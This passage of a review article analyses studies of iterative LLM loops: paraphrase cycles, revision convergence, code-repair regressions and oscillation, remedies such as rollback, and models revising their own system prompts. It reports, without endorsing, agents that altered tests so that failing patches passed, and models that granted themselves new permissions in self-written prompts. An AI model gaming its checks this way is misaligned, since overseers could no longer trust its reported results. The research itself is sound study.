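Suppose a sentence has three acceptable wordings, and a model choosing freely would pick A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%. When told to paraphrase, the model cannot reuse the current wording, so it divides its probability between the other two in the same proportions as before.

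| Current version | Next is A | Next is B | Next is C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

If the model always takes the most likely option, it rewrites A as B, and both B and C as A. Every run ends up alternating between A and B, the two most probable wordings. This doesn't require any memory of having used A, because A is the most probable wording whenever B is excluded.

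If the model samples from the table instead, a run that starts at A has a 0.81 probability of being back at A two rounds later. Strict alternation for 14 rounds is much less likely, at about 5%. But if the loop picks the likeliest of ten candidates, it moves from A to C only when all ten are C, which happens about once in a million times, so strict alternation for 14 rounds becomes almost certain. The experiment's selection rule therefore made its loops much closer to deterministic than one would expect from a temperature of 0.6. Real paragraphs have far more than three possible wordings, so the effect is weaker than in the example, but it still makes the loops more deterministic.

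The researchers' comparison supports this. Periodicity fell when they used either a random candidate or the least probable one as the next input. Choosing the least probable candidate preserved less of the original meaning, so they recommend choosing at random.

Their second piece of evidence is based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict. They calculated the perplexity of each version given the one before it and given the one after it. Earlier versions were hard to predict from later ones at first, because a paraphrase gives few clues to the exact wording of a human original. Within a few rounds both values had fallen to similar low levels, so the model could predict the previous version from the current one about as easily as the next. Two wordings that lead to each other would produce this pattern. The evidence is limited, though, because choosing the most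 probable candidate favours low perplexity, and a text that had almost stopped changing would also be easy to predict in both directions.

If this explanation is right, a model that also sees the previous version and has to differ from both should be unable to go straight back. In the toy example, a run that has gone from A to B must continue to C. At C it can't use B, so it returns to A, and the cycle has period three. Wang and colleagues ran this test and found a period of three. Showing a model its recent history and telling it not to repeat that history may therefore lengthen a cycle without ending it.

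### Attempts to break the cycle

The researchers tried several other ways of disrupting the loop, mostly on paragraphs. The alternation persisted when they chose one of four similar prompts at random each round, and when they rotated among GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The models seem to tend toward some of the same wording, since the other models' paraphrases became more predictable to Llama 3 8B over the rounds.

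Raising the temperature from 0.6 to as much as 1.5 made successive versions differ more, but the pattern was still visible. Higher temperatures produced nonsense. If the researchers kept their usual selection rule in this test, it would have removed some of the added randomness. The longer prompt that asked for variety lowered the score from 0.80 to 0.67.

In another test, they edited 5% of the text after every round. Replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, as one would expect if the model mostly substitutes synonyms anyway. Random insertions and deletions lowered it to 0.66, and swapping words lowered it to 0.62. These figures are hard to interpret on their own because the random edits themselves make versions two rounds apart differ, even if the model's behaviour hasn't changed.

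Wang and colleagues also predicted that other reversible tasks would produce cycles, and reported scores of 0.87 for translation between English and Chinese and 0.65 for switching between formal and informal style. But in both tasks the instruction alternates from round to round, so the output has to alternate too. The score here measures whether a round trip returns to the same text, and when a translation does so exactly, the text in each language is a fixed point of the round trip. The instruction stays the same for polishing (0.86) and for rewriting in simpler language (0.83). Those scores could reflect either alternation or texts that had nearly stopped changing, although the researchers interpreted their distance plots as showing alternation.

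*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of partial similarity by counting a return only when a sentence comes back character for character. The researchers had four models rephrase each of 450 opening sentences from book summaries, film scripts and news stories for 50 rounds. Under greedy decoding, the loops typically reached a fixed point or a short cycle within a few rounds. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue".

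The loops were much less regular with ordinary sampling and no choice among ten candidates. Qwen kept switching between "begin" and "start", but Llama 3.1 8B expanded the same five-word sentence into one of more than 30 words about setting the stage and laying a solid foundation. Geng and colleagues ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 rounds and found that between 66% and 76% of its runs, depending on the dataset, were still producing new sentences in the last 50 rounds. Only 5–11% had narrowed to three or fewer sentences by then. Many sentences recurred, but few runs had entered a short exact cycle. Wang's team gave the same model a periodicity score of 0.83, so a high score can occur with many small variations around two preferred wordings.

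### Revising abstracts until they stop changing

In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a very different pattern when they asked a model to improve a text. They had GPT-5.5 revise the abstracts of 50 papers from a 2025 machine-learning conference for ten rounds, giving it only the paper's title and current abstract each time. They ran each abstract once at temperature 0 and once at the default temperature, with the model's reasoning step turned off.

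At temperature 0, every abstract reached a round in which the model returned it unchanged, after 2.6 rounds on average. The first revision changed about 6% of the characters, and the tenth changed 0.03%. At the default temperature, the average size of an edit closely followed the curve

Δ(t) = 0.0585 e^(−0.923t) + 0.0070

where t is the number of rounds already completed. The first term shrinks by about 60% per round, since e^(−0.923) is roughly 0.40. The second is a floor. Even after the text has largely settled, each round still changes about 0.7% of it, or roughly ten characters in an abstract of 1,500.

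If the researchers had used the periodicity score, these loops would have scored as more cyclic than any in the paraphrasing study. Adding the sizes of adjacent edits from the fitted curve gives an average distance of at most about 0.02 between versions two rounds apart, which means a score of about 0.98 or more.

The paper calls an abstract that comes back unchanged an exact fixed point, but this is too strong when the model samples its output. At the default temperature, 47 runs (94%) had an unchanged round at some point, but only 28 (56%) were unchanged in the last round, so at least 19 abstracts came back unchanged once and then changed again. If a settled text had a 56% chance of coming back unchanged in every round, independently of earlier rounds, the chance of at least one unchanged round in three would be 91%, even though no text would be permanently fixed.

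There is a smaller discrepancy at temperature 0. In all 50 runs, at least one round left the text unchanged, but in four of them the last round still changed it. In a separate set of 15 abstracts from 2020, the last round changed three. Once a deterministic rule returns a text unchanged, it will always do so, which means the system was not fully deterministic even at temperature 0. Rounding effects like those in Jones's loops may be the cause.

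Wu and colleagues also report a weaker, more useful standard than the exact one. They count an abstract as approximately settled if two consecutive rounds each change less than 2% of the characters and change the word count by less than 3%. Every run met this standard, after 2.4 rounds on average at the default temperature and 1.4 at temperature 0. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping a revision loop once the text meets it.

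They saw no evidence of persistent oscillation, but their main measure compares only adjacent versions. A model that added a hyphen in one round and removed it in the next would produce small edits indefinitely, and those edits would be part of the 0.7% floor. Peitek, Hess and Apel (2026) note this limitation in their own study of repeated code rewriting, *From Restructuring to Stabilization*, and compare every version with all earlier ones.

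The settled abstracts may also be better than the originals. Gemini 3.5 Flash compared the original, the first revision and the tenth revision for ten of the abstracts, and rated the tenth revision best every time. It also judged that all ten had kept their meaning. But the sample is small, there was only one AI judge, and two models may favor the same kind of scientific prose.

### Does the instruction explain the difference?

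"Paraphrase this" requires a change, while "improve this" lets the model leave a good text unchanged. In the toy example, this difference alone turns a cycle into a fixed point. If the model may keep the current wording, its most likely output from every version, including A itself, is A. It ranks the versions as before, but at A it no longer has to move to its second choice.

The prompt in the abstract study instructed GPT-5.5 to revise only where this produced a genuine improvement, to keep any sentence that was already optimal, and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing and synonym substitution. The alternation in the paraphrasing study was mainly synonym substitution, so this prompt discouraged the behaviour that would have produced a similar cycle. With a bare request to improve a text, the revisions might not settle as quickly.

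The two studies also differ in most other respects. GPT-5.5 is a much newer model than any that Wang and colleagues tested. The revision study used conference abstracts that had already been polished, whereas the paraphrasing study used a mix of news, reviews, stories and other everyday writing. The paraphrasing loop chose among ten candidates, while the revision loop used a single output. One study compared versions two rounds apart, and the other compared consecutive versions. Any of these differences could explain part of the contrast.

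Peitek and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the instruction, because they held the model and the texts constant. They had GPT-5.1 rewrite 230 Java files for five rounds at temperature 0, giving it only the current code each time. One prompt asked for improved readability, and two others added "especially with respect to identifier naming" or "especially with respect to comments". Identifiers are the names of variables, functions and other parts of a program.

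Under the general prompt, the share of unchanged lines rose from 45% in the first round to 92% in the fifth. Under the naming prompt, the model was still renaming things on about 20% of lines in the later rounds. Changing a few words in the prompt was therefore enough to keep the model making changes when it would otherwise have mostly stopped.

This result may occur because many names are about equally good. Once the prompt directs attention to names, the model can always find another acceptable one, and the instruction gives no standard for when a name is good enough. A simple distinction between requiring and permitting change does not explain the result, because all three prompts allowed the model to leave the code alone.

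The researchers describe the constant renaming as oscillation, but a count of renamed lines does not show whether the old names came back. For the original files, similarity between versions rose steadily, which looks more like gradual settling. The clearest sign of reversal came under the comments prompt, in files where the researchers had scrambled the names or deleted the comments. There, versions two rounds apart were often more alike than consecutive ones. But the similarity measure covers only changed lines, and few lines changed in the later rounds, so this reversal affected a small part of each file.

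A model told to change a text can also keep returning to the same structures, even when the details differ. In *Mutation Without Variation*, the researchers repeatedly told Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to mutate a small program that steers an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid result for 300 steps, without selecting for quality, and tried 50 wordings of the instruction. To compare structures, they replaced details such as directions and actions with placeholders. In 87% of runs, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a structure that had already appeared. The model was mostly changing details, such as replacing left with right, within a few templates.

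The study also compared the model with a conventional algorithm, a baseline that the paraphrasing experiments lack. The algorithm replaced random parts of the same programs, with a limit on their size, and did not converge in a comparable way. The repetition therefore came from the model's biases rather than a shortage of possible programs.

An instruction to change a text does not always prevent a fixed point. When Geng and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rephrase whole paragraphs, the sentence "I don't think so." stayed the same through all 50 rounds of one run. A model may leave a short sentence unchanged despite the instruction if the sentence has few natural alternatives. Conversely, Tacheny's request for a slightly more fluent sentence allowed the model to stop making changes, yet two phrases kept alternating.

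The effect of the instruction depends on what alternatives the model has. A loop is most likely to alternate when the instruction calls for a change and two versions are clearly better than the rest. If many versions are about equally good, the model may wander among them instead. Giving the same recent model the same texts, and varying only whether it could return them unchanged, would separate the effect of the instruction from the other differences. The same comparison would be useful for loops in which a model revises its own system prompt.

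### Drift and stagnation

A model can also keep rewriting a text without improving it, even if it never returns to an earlier version. *The Mirror Loop* (DeVilling, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection tasks, in 144 runs of ten rounds each. In half of the runs, the model received only its previous answer and an instruction to improve or correct it without adding new information. The average edit distance between successive answers fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds 6 and 7. It fell by 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and by 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy on arithmetic and code stayed level or declined slightly even as the answers changed less.

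Although the paper is subtitled "Recursive Non-Convergence", its measurements show texts moving towards stability on average. The answers did not converge on the truth, however, and many individual runs were still changing. Using a threshold of 0.05, averaged over three rounds, DeVilling found that only nine of GPT-4o-mini's 24 runs without outside information had levelled off. DeVilling did not test whether the remaining changes were reversals, new wordings or a mixture.

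In the other half of the runs, the model received one external check, such as a calculation or a verified fact, in round 3. The size of its edits rose by 28%, from 0.148 in round 2 to 0.190 in round 4. DeVilling takes this as evidence that outside information restarts genuine revision. But new text in a prompt usually changes the output whether or not it improves the answer, so the increase does not by itself show that the check corrected anything.

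Javaji and colleagues found drift and stagnation in a 12-turn study of research ideas, code and mathematics. They gave four models 50 problems of each kind and compared vague instructions, such as "improve it", with specific ones, such as to make an idea more novel or code faster. After the first turn, each model saw only its own previous output and the instruction, not the original problem.

For research ideas, the outcome depended heavily on the model. Llama 3.1 8B stagnated. By turn 12, fewer than 9% of its short phrases were new, though its answers had grown up to 16 times longer. Claude Sonnet 4, told repeatedly to make its ideas more novel and surprising, was still writing 84% new phrases at turn 12. One of its ideas began as a swarm of small sensors that follow ocean currents, became quantum-entangled organisms by turn 3, and by turn 12 described the ocean as the universe's unfinished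 autobiography. An AI judge's rating for originality rose from 6 to 9 out of 10, while feasibility fell from 5 to 1. The model was following its instruction closely, but that instruction didn't mention feasibility, and the model could no longer see the original request, which did.

In mathematics, asking the model to explain each step in more detail worked best. Final accuracy reached 76% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with less than about 20% in many runs that asked for an alternative method. Most new correct answers appeared in turns 8 to 12. This does not fit the two-state model with constant rates, where accuracy moves steadily toward its resting point and the largest gains come first. It is also surprising that an 8-billion-parameter model beat Claude on problems this hard, and since a Gemini model did the grading, the result needs an independent check.

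In one mathematical run, Claude returned to an answer it had abandoned. Asked for the smallest number with a certain property, it answered 15 in turn 2, switched to the correct answer of 14 in turns 3 to 6, and went back to 15 from turn 7 to the end. The test for a cycle of period two would miss this because Claude gave 14 for four turns before returning to 15. It also isn't a cycle in any useful sense, since Claude then stayed with the wrong answer.

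The results for code were the worst. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, did best on the first turn, with Claude passing 90% of tasks in one condition. Their pass rates often fell to nearly zero by turn 4. Under vague instructions, Claude's programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. Some of the decline in pass rates may be due to the experiment's design, because a model that can't see the original task can easily drop a requirement or rename something that the tests rely on.

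Even so, a failure was not always permanent. In one plotting task, Llama 3.1 8B's program passed its tests for four turns, failed in turn 5 because a function was no longer defined, failed in turn 6 because of an unclosed string, and passed in turns 7 to 12. The model never saw the test results, so it was not reacting to the failures.

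## Code repair that undoes earlier fixes

In the coding experiment by Javaji and colleagues, the model received no test results. In a repair loop, by contrast, a checker such as a compiler, a set of tests or a security scanner examines the code and reports what failed. The model then rewrites the code, and the checker examines the new version. The loop ends when nothing fails or it reaches a round limit.

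Suppose a program has to read files from a cloud folder called "reports" and save its results there. A model writes the program's permission rule, and each version has to pass two checks. A security scanner rejects any rule that covers more than one folder, and a trial deployment tests whether the program runs. Version A allows every action on every folder, so the program runs, but the scanner rejects the rule as too broad. The model narrows it to version B, which allows only reading from "reports". The scanner accepts this, but the deployment fails with the message "access denied" because the program can't save its results. If the model sees only version B and this message, and it usually responds to a denied request by allowing everything, it writes version A again. The loop then keeps alternating between A and B.

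A third version, C, which allows reading and writing only in "reports", would pass both checks. In some other cycles, no version can meet every requirement. The loop does not reach C because neither failure report mentions the other requirement. Running both checks in every round would not help, because each version fails only one of them, so the model would still receive one failure report at a time.

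Real repair loops often work well. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to five attempts at short programming problems, with the execution errors returned each time. Self-repair improved the results of all seven. *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026) reports that reasoning models kept improving over successive rounds, while other models levelled off early. Models often fixed syntax and runtime errors quickly but had more difficulty with logical errors. In *Rethinking Automated Program Repair* (2026), most successful repairs came within the first five rounds. However, a count of solved problems does not show how often a rewrite broke something that had worked.

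### Security checks that pass and then fail

In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) tracked individual checks through each repair. They had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large write configuration files for Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers, storage and permissions from a written description. One program validated the syntax, and a scanner called Checkov tested security. The model received a summary of the errors and tried again, up to five times. With 458 tasks, four prompt styles and three temperatures, this produced 5,968 repair histories. These contained 4,440 pairs of consecutive rounds in which both rounds had security results.

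A regression is a check that passes in one round and fails in the next. One check can apply to several parts of a configuration, so it can pass in some places and fail in others. Suppose a file defines two storage areas, both encrypted, and the next version encrypts only one. Under the researchers' standard definition, this is a regression because the encryption check now fails for one of the areas. Under their strict definition, it is not, because a check must go from passing everywhere it applies to failing everywhere it applies.

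At least one regression appeared in 823 histories (13.8%) under the standard definition and in 194 (3.3%) under the strict one. The standard count is too high in one respect, because it includes checks whose results did not change. If one storage area passes and another fails in both rounds, the check counts as a regression because it passed somewhere before and fails somewhere now. The strict count is too low because it excludes a change that leaves nine of ten storage areas unprotected. Agyekum and Santos treat 3.3% as their defensible estimate and 13.8% as an upper bound. They ran each configuration only once and describe even the strict figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

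Of the 2,639 standard regressions, 967 (36.6%) later reversed, mostly in the next round. Of the 282 strict regressions, 44% reversed. These reversals are not evidence of a tendency to alternate. Roughly 80% of checks passed in a typical round, so if each round's results had been independent of the last, about 80% of regressions would have reversed one round later, but only about 29% did. Some regressions occurred in the last round and could not reverse, and the checks that regressed may have been harder than average. Even so, broken checks seem to have stayed broken more often than independent attempts would predict.

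Regressions tended to accompany large rewrites. Steps with a standard regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps. In 79% of the steps with a regression, the model had restructured the configuration, for example by adding or removing whole blocks, and lost settings from the earlier version.

### An oscillation rate that exceeds the regression rate

Agyekum and Santos also report that 1,698 histories (28.5%) contained an oscillating check, meaning one that passed, failed and passed again, or failed, passed and failed again. Both patterns include a regression, which is a change from passing to failing. If the researchers had counted oscillations and regressions on the same data, the oscillation rate could not exceed the regression rate of 13.8%. One permission check oscillated in 925 histories but had only 298 regressions in the entire dataset.

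The paper does not explain this, but its descriptions of the data suggest several explanations. One is that the regression count covers only consecutive rounds that both have security results. If a check passed in round 1, had no result in round 2 and failed in round 3, the regression count would skip the change, while the oscillation count might include it. There could be many such cases. The published totals for each round add up to 12,826 sets of security results. These come from at most 5,968 histories, so they form at least 6,858 pairs of successive results, but the regression count used only 4,440. If both totals describe the same histories, the regression count left out at least 2,418 pairs.

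Mixed results could inflate the oscillation count. Suppose a check fails for the only permission policy in a file, and the next version has two policies, one that passes and one that fails. This is not a regression, because nothing passed before. But if the counting software recorded the second version as a pass followed by a failure, the sequence would be fail, pass, fail, which would count as an oscillation. The three checks that oscillated most often all concern permissions, where mixed results are common. There were 1,017 access control regressions under the standard definition and 26 under the strict one, yet the reported oscillation rate is the same under both.

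A third possibility is that some histories combine separate runs of the same task. The regression count leaves out two records with the same round number, but the paper does not state whether the oscillation count does too.

The 13.8% figure is too low if the gaps between rounds explain the difference, and the 28.5% figure is too high if mixed results or combined runs explain it. Until someone recomputes both from the same pairs of results, 28.5% is not a reliable estimate of how often repair loops oscillate. The reversed regressions are better evidence, and they all occur in the 13.8% of histories that contain a regression, or the 3.3% under the strict definition.

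Agyekum and Santos suggest that the models were cycling between permission rules that satisfied different subsets of the checks, as in the example with versions A and B. This is plausible, since the feedback never indicated which checks a model's previous version had passed. They did not compare the rules to test this explanation.

### Reporting the best result so far

According to Agyekum and Santos, earlier studies of this kind of loop reported the highest pass rate reached so far at each round, which can never fall. If four successive versions pass 70%, 85%, 75% and 80% of their checks, the reported rates are 70%, 85%, 85% and 85%, so the drop and partial recovery don't show. This measure is fair for a system that stores every version and returns the best one, but misleading for a system that returns the latest version, since the user would get the one that passes 80%.

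Recording the best result separately for each check would be worse. In the permission example, each check has passed at least once by the second round, so the loop would appear to have met 100% of its requirements even though no version meets both. The ordinary score doesn't show the cycle either, since A and B each pass one of the two checks and so both score 50%. Detecting the alternation requires a record of each check's result in every round.

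Agyekum and Santos therefore published the pass rate of the current version in each round.

| Repair round | Histories with security results | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (first draft) | 2,649 | 73.2% |
| 1 | 3,151 | 74.7% |
| 2 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| 3 | 1,878 | 83.1% |
| 4 | 1,393 | 83.4% |
| 5 | 1,029 | 82.6% |

They attribute the drop in round 5 to checks that had passed and then failed, and they recommend stopping after round 3, when the average has nearly reached its peak. But a history ends once its code passes every check, so each row describes a different group. The number of histories falls by 364 between rounds 4 and 5. If all 364 ended because they reached 100%, the other 1,029 averaged about 77.5% in round 4 and gained five points to reach 82.6% in round 5. Some histories probably ended for other reasons, so the true change is uncertain. The averages alone do not show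 whether a fifth round does harm, and finding out would require comparing the same histories in both rounds.

### Rising error counts and repeated code

Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Porting Declarative UI to HarmonyOS*, studied a loop in which a compiler checked code written by models. The models translated 200 screen layouts, half from Android and half from iOS, into the language used by Huawei's HarmonyOS, and received the compiler's error messages for up to five rounds. Strong models did well. Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced code that compiled for about a quarter of the files without feedback, and for 85% of the Android files and 95% of the iOS files with it. Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model, rose from zero to only 20% for Android and 6% for iOS.

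In the smaller model's first round of repairs, the average number of errors in the Android files fell from 58.3 to 11.6, mostly because the model deleted duplicate declarations that the compiler had reported. After that, progress nearly stopped. In 73–85% of files, the error count rose again in at least one round. Zheng and colleagues call this oscillation, but the term includes increases caused by entirely new mistakes. The duplicate declarations were a clearer case of fixes being undone. They had vanished from the Android files by round four and then reappeared, because the model rewrote the whole file each time and could reintroduce an error it had already fixed.

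In 31% of the repair rounds for Android files and 23% of those for iOS files, the model returned exactly the code it had received. By the fifth round, these shares had reached 51% and 53%. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so if the prompt contains only the current code and the compiler's message, a file that comes back unchanged has reached a fixed point with its errors still in place, and more rounds cannot help it. Doubling the limit to ten rounds repaired only three of the 80 remaining Android files and one of the 94 remaining iOS files.

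The smaller model got stuck for a different reason from the one in the permission example. The compiler could report that a command did not exist, but not which command to use instead, and the model did not know the language well enough to work it out. When Zheng and colleagues supplied this knowledge in advance, through a verified skeleton of each file and a worked example, the share of files that compiled rose to 70% for Android and 64% for iOS.

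Stronger models can get stuck too. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tested GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four sets of programming problems. The first repair attempt produced 53% of the total improvement. Of the programs that never recovered, about 38% stayed the same for ten attempts when the model received only a critique of its latest version, compared with about 49% when it received all of its earlier attempts. Providing the full record did not raise the recovery rate, and lowered it by 7.5 percentage points on the hardest problems. A model that received both A and B might escape the permission cycle, but these results suggest that a longer record can also make a model more likely to repeat itself.

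### Repairing code that already works

Unlike a compiler, a language model used as the checker in a repair loop may report errors that do not exist. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, examined Self-Refine on competitive programming problems. Critic models reported flaws in correct programs, and the revising model introduced bugs while trying to fix the supposed flaws. Self-Refine did not reliably increase the share of problems solved and often lowered it. Replacing the critic with a smaller, cheaper model made the regressions worse and raised the total cost, because the loop ran for more rounds.

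Wang-Lin and colleagues measured how often this happens when the loop has no outside checker. They ran their bug-fixing loop in 16 settings, combining two models, two temperatures, working or broken starting programs, and two ways of editing. In 15 of them, the model broke working programs at a higher rate than it repaired broken ones.

The size of the edits also mattered, and small edits did more harm than full rewrites, contrary to what the Terraform results would suggest. Starting from working programs and always taking the most probable output, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite broke 29% of working versions per round when limited to one small edit at a time, and 17% when it rewrote the whole file. Small edits also produced more and longer cycles. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a full rewrite lets the model keep the program's logic consistent, while a small edit may require a compensating change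 in the next round.

Agyekum and Santos, by contrast, associate regressions with large rewrites and recommend minimal changes. Their evidence is a correlation, and a difficult task could cause both a large rewrite and a regression. Wang-Lin and colleagues varied the editing method directly, but their loop had no checker, so the model got no signal when a program already worked. Neither study shows which way of editing is safer in a loop with a reliable checker.

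Agents that work on whole software projects choose their own edits and run their own tests, which gives them more ways to go wrong. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) examined 150 reported bugs in real Python projects that at least one of three tools, all using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had failed to fix. The researchers identified 342 failures and sorted them into 25 types. In "non-progressive iteration", an agent kept editing the same piece of code and produced nearly identical patches. In "blind strategy switching", it dropped one approach after a failed test and tried an unrelated one, leaving incompatible fragments behind. In "context amnesia", it lost track of its own edits and tried to replace text that was no longer there.

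Only some of these failures would count as oscillation. Switching between unrelated strategies is closer to drift unless the agent returns to one it had abandoned, and the catalogue does not count how often that happens. Agents also repeat failed commands, which is different from reversing a fix. In another type of failure, "validation retreat", an agent whose patch failed sometimes changed the test to suit the patch, which affects any remedy that relies on tests.

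### Ways to prevent reversals

The simplest remedy is to store every version and return the one with the best score. This prevents a late mistake from reaching the user, but it does not change the loop. In the permission example, A and B have equal scores, so the system would return a rule that fails one check.

A stricter acceptance rule can stop the cycle. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tests a system called DRAGO, in which a model translates a written problem into a formal specification for a solver. Fixed rules, rather than another model, check the specification for errors, such as having a different number of objects from the problem. DRAGO accepts a rewrite only if it has fewer serious errors than the current version, so the accepted versions cannot form a cycle. A specification that starts with five serious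 errors can go through at most five accepted rewrites.

Across five benchmarks and four models, DRAGO broke 1.3% of the specifications that were initially correct, while repair guided by a model's own critique broke 11.8%. DRAGO also solved 8.7 percentage points more problems. These differences reflect the combined effect of better diagnosis and the acceptance rule. DRAGO still breaks some correct specifications because its fixed rules cannot detect every error, so a rewrite can reduce the number of detected errors and still be wrong.

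In the permission example, DRAGO's rule would reject B because it has as many failures as A. The system would then stop, since it ends the loop at the first rejected rewrite. This would prevent the cycle but leave the user with a rule that is too broad. To fix that, the model would have to go straight from A to C.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, tested a form of rollback. Their models wrote a short program and changed it seven times to meet new requests, such as checking for invalid inputs or storing earlier results. The original tests still had to pass after every change. If a new version passed fewer tests than the one before, the system gave the model the last version that had worked and let it try once more. It kept the second attempt only if that attempt passed at least as many tests as the first.

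With rollback, the share of programs that ended up passing fewer tests than at the start fell from 43.2% to 12.5% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 72.9% to 54.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Part of this improvement is to be expected, because the system decided when to roll back using the same tests that the researchers used to measure the result. DeepSeek's programs also started 3.5 percentage points higher in the rollback run, before rollback could have had any effect.

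This version of rollback would not stop the permission cycle, because it compares the number of passing tests, and A and B each pass one. To detect the swap, the system has to compare the results of each test individually.

Agyekum and Santos propose this kind of comparison, in which a system would lock the checks that already pass and let the model change only what fails. Locking would reject B for breaking the deployment and accept C. They did not implement it, and it would block repairs that have to break one thing temporarily to fix another. They also advise against stopping a loop at the first regression, because more than a third of the regressions in their data later reversed.

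Other evidence also counts against very strict acceptance rules. *Improving Code Efficiency with Iterative Refinement using LLMs* describes a system that rewrites programs to run faster. It reports that earlier methods accepted only measured improvements, which made them sensitive to noise and prone to overfitting the tests they could see. A looser rule that put correctness first and left room for exploration gave better results on unseen tests. A strict rule can also lead to more damage in places the checker does not examine. Agyekum and Santos cite evidence from general-purpose code that requiring each version to satisfy a security scanner raised the rate of hidden security degradation from 12.5% to 20.8%.

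Another remedy is to alter the model's internal activity. Wang-Lin and colleagues found a pattern of activity in Qwen 2.5 7B that corresponded to its belief that code contained a bug. Suppressing this pattern stopped the loop, so every working program survived, but the model repaired none of the broken ones. Liu and colleagues instead added a second agent to review the first one's plans and interrupt it when it appeared stuck. The pair fixed 24 of 108 bugs that the first agent had failed to fix alone. A newer model working alone fixed only seven of them, so a fresh attempt probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

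Agyekum and Santos also suggest telling the model when a check that used to pass has just failed, but they did not test this either. In the permission example, a message at version B that the deployment had worked until the last change might lead the model to restore only the permission to write. The closest test is by Ma and colleagues, who restated all earlier requirements before each new request. This raised the final share of passing tests by about four percentage points for each model, far less than rollback did, and combining the two was no better than rollback alone. When they classified 384 failures by hand, 56% came from new code that conflicted with old code, and only 21% from forgotten requirements. A general reminder does little to prevent accidental conflicts, whereas a message naming the newly broken check would at least alert the model to them.

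## Models that keep revising their own instructions

No test shows that a chatbot's instructions are broken in the way a compiler error shows that code is broken. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) had six models revise their own system prompts, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins. Each run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a new version, tested it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopted it, drafted another, or declared that no further change would help. When it adopted a version, it also wrote a note to its successor, so the loop kept some memory of earlier rounds.

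Each run had one of three goals. "Freedom" set no goal, "happiness" asked for a happier version of the model, and "improvement" asked for a better version and let the model decide what "better" meant. The instructions always told the model it was free to stop. Each model did three runs per goal, for a total of 54 runs across all models, and runs were normally limited to 20 versions.

### Which models stopped

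| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | All runs | Drafts not adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 43.8% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 3.6% |
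| Total | 15 of 18 | 9 of 18 | 7 of 18 | 57% | |

Stroganov concludes that stopping depends more on the model than on the goal. The Claude models stopped in all six of their runs under each goal, usually within three versions. But including them makes the goal seem less important than it was for the other models, which stopped in 9 of 12 runs under freedom, 3 of 12 under happiness and 1 of 12 under improvement.

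Each condition had three runs, so one different outcome would change a model's rate for that goal by 33 percentage points. Grok-4's rate of zero for the improvement goal is also less certain than it looks, because a context length limit ended those runs at version 18 or 19.

The models that adopted the fewest of their drafts were also the ones that always stopped, but the relationship is loose. Gemini 3 Pro discarded far more drafts than Grok-4 but stopped much less often. The discard rate also counts early attempts at a version the model later adopted, so a high rate can reflect careful redrafting as well as decisions to keep the old prompt.

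### Drift, accumulation and oscillation

The runs that did not stop fall into three groups. In GPT-4o's runs, the prompt mostly drifts. Stroganov let one of its improvement runs go past the usual limit, and it reached 101 versions without stopping. The prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words for most of the run, but about 30% of the distinct words in a typical version were not in the one before. The model described version 50 as a significant improvement, but it had kept the same eight sections from version 49 and mainly swapped adjectives, such as "Enhanced" for "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" for "Dynamic".

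This comparison covers only consecutive versions, so it can't show whether discarded words came back later. Stroganov also tracked 14 groups of words for values such as honesty and safety. GPT-4o kept adding and dropping groups, while the number in the prompt stayed about the same. With only 14 groups, it must eventually bring some back, so the drift in wording probably includes some oscillation in the values the prompt mentions.

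Grok-4 in the improvement condition and GPT-5.1 in the happiness condition mostly made their prompts longer. One Grok-4 prompt grew from 78 words to 212 as the model added more values to a list. Late in another run, one new version only added "health literacy". GPT-5.1 kept giving itself new permissions, such as to feel glad or to relax into its constraints, and its prompts grew from about 400 words to between 900 and 2,800.

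The clearest oscillation came from Gemini 3 Pro in the happiness condition. In the run that Stroganov charted, the model gave itself a series of personas, several of which recurred. The Gardener (or Cultivator) appeared in versions 5, 11, 15 and 20, the Weaver in versions 10, 14 and 19, and Resonance in versions 7, 12 and 16. The wording was largely new each time, so comparing strings would not have revealed the pattern.

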